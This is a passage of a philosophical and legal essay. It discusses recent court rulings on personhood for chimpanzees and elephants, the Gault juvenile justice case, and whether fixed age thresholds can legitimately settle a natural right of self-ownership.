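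In July 2026, Michigan's highest court refused to hear a case about chimpanzees, as Pluta reported in *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo* (2026). One justice, Elizabeth Welch, would have heard it because of evidence that chimpanzees think, love and grieve, according to Coleman's *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees* (2026). In October a Pennsylvania court rejected a petition for five elephants. "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ," Kunselman wrote in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* (2026), adopting a lower court's reasoning. State law counts corporations and trusts as persons, but the lower court took a natural person to be a human being and left any change to the legislature.

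Scarman also thought that legislators should draw any rigid lines, but he concluded that until they acted, judges should apply a flexible principle. The Pennsylvania judges kept the old line instead. Hawaii's highest court heard arguments on 9 November about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, but had not ruled when Ladao reported on the hearing in *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants* (2026). Angarone (2026), in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*, reports that the elephants' lawyers lost in the lower courts and want a hearing on whether the elephants can go free. Fahey (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, supports the lawyers.

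### The power to say who is rational

Desyllas warns that if rights depended on demonstrated rationality, a self-declared rational elite could judge who deserves them. The history of American juvenile courts, which Rothbard describes, shows that this danger is real.

In 1964 a judge in Arizona sent Gerald Gault, aged fifteen, to a state institution for up to six years over an indecent telephone call. An adult would have faced at most a fifty-dollar fine or two months in jail. Gault had no lawyer, and the neighbour who complained never appeared in court. When the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 1967, Justice Abe Fortas described the theory behind such proceedings, which held that children had a right "not to liberty but to custody" and that the state therefore took nothing from them by locking them up.

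The ruling protected only children accused of acts that would be crimes for adults. Others came to court for playing truant, running away or being "incorrigible". Rothbard cites a study in which these boys spent an average of 16.3 months in institutions, compared with 10.7 months for boys who had committed crimes. In a Hawaiian training school, nearly 70 per cent of the girls but only 13 per cent of the boys were there for "immorality". Rothbard chose these figures to support his case against the state, but they come from other people's research. They also show that judges locked children up for running away, which Rothbard takes as proof of self-ownership.

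A fixed age would not have prevented this, because everyone in these courts was already below a fixed age limit. That limit removed the children's ordinary protections, and vague words like "incorrigible" gave officials wide discretion over them. Some of the remedies were procedural, including notice of the charges, a lawyer and the chance to question witnesses. A test of reason needs similar safeguards, along with a narrow question and a judge who gains nothing from the answer.

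For adults, a firm age limit has another advantage. Schapiro, following the philosopher Francis Schrag, asks what changes at the age of majority that could justify dividing humanity into two unequal classes. Even if little changes at eighteen, there is a reason to act as though something did. If officials may judge which adults reason well enough to run their own lives, many people will have to defend their freedom, some of them against officials who want their property or obedience. This is a good reason to keep a strong presumption that every adult is competent, but not a reason to ignore a fifteen-year-old who can show that she understands.

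### Whether a convention can settle a natural right

All these rules are human inventions, but Vallentyne thinks that people own themselves whatever the law says. If a parliament cannot abolish that right, it is puzzling how it could decide when someone acquires it.

One answer is that the law tells officials what to presume but does not decide who has the right, so a person keeps the right when the presumption is wrong. On this view, if a fifteen-year-old fully understands her operation, a surgeon who ignores her wrongs her, even if the law told him to ignore her. A fixed age is then acceptable only if she has some way to show that the presumption is wrong in her case, as the Gillick ruling allows for consent.

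That answer assumes there is already a fact about whether she owns herself. If the threshold is vague, there may be no such fact for people in the grey area, and a convention could then help settle their status. People have a natural duty not to endanger others on the road, but nothing in nature determines which side they should drive on. Once the law requires driving on the left, driving on the right wrongs other people. In the same way, a law might complete the natural right of self-ownership by settling who has it where morality does not. It would have no such authority over clear cases, so a society could not use it to take away the rights of competent disabled adults.

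The comparison is imperfect because all drivers gain from having a rule and hardly care which side of the road it requires, while a girl whose refusal the surgeon overrides would have preferred a lower age and had no vote on it. The best answer to her is that the rule was the same for everybody, that the people who chose it would not profit from it, and that morality alone did not give her the final say.

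Conventions can also differ between countries. Suppose a fourteen-year-old in the grey area flies from a country where patients may refuse surgery at fourteen to one where they must be sixteen. If the law completes her right, she loses the right to refuse when she lands. This is no stranger than having to drive on the other side of the road, but a defender of self-ownership who accepts it can no longer say that the girl's right is wholly independent of the state.
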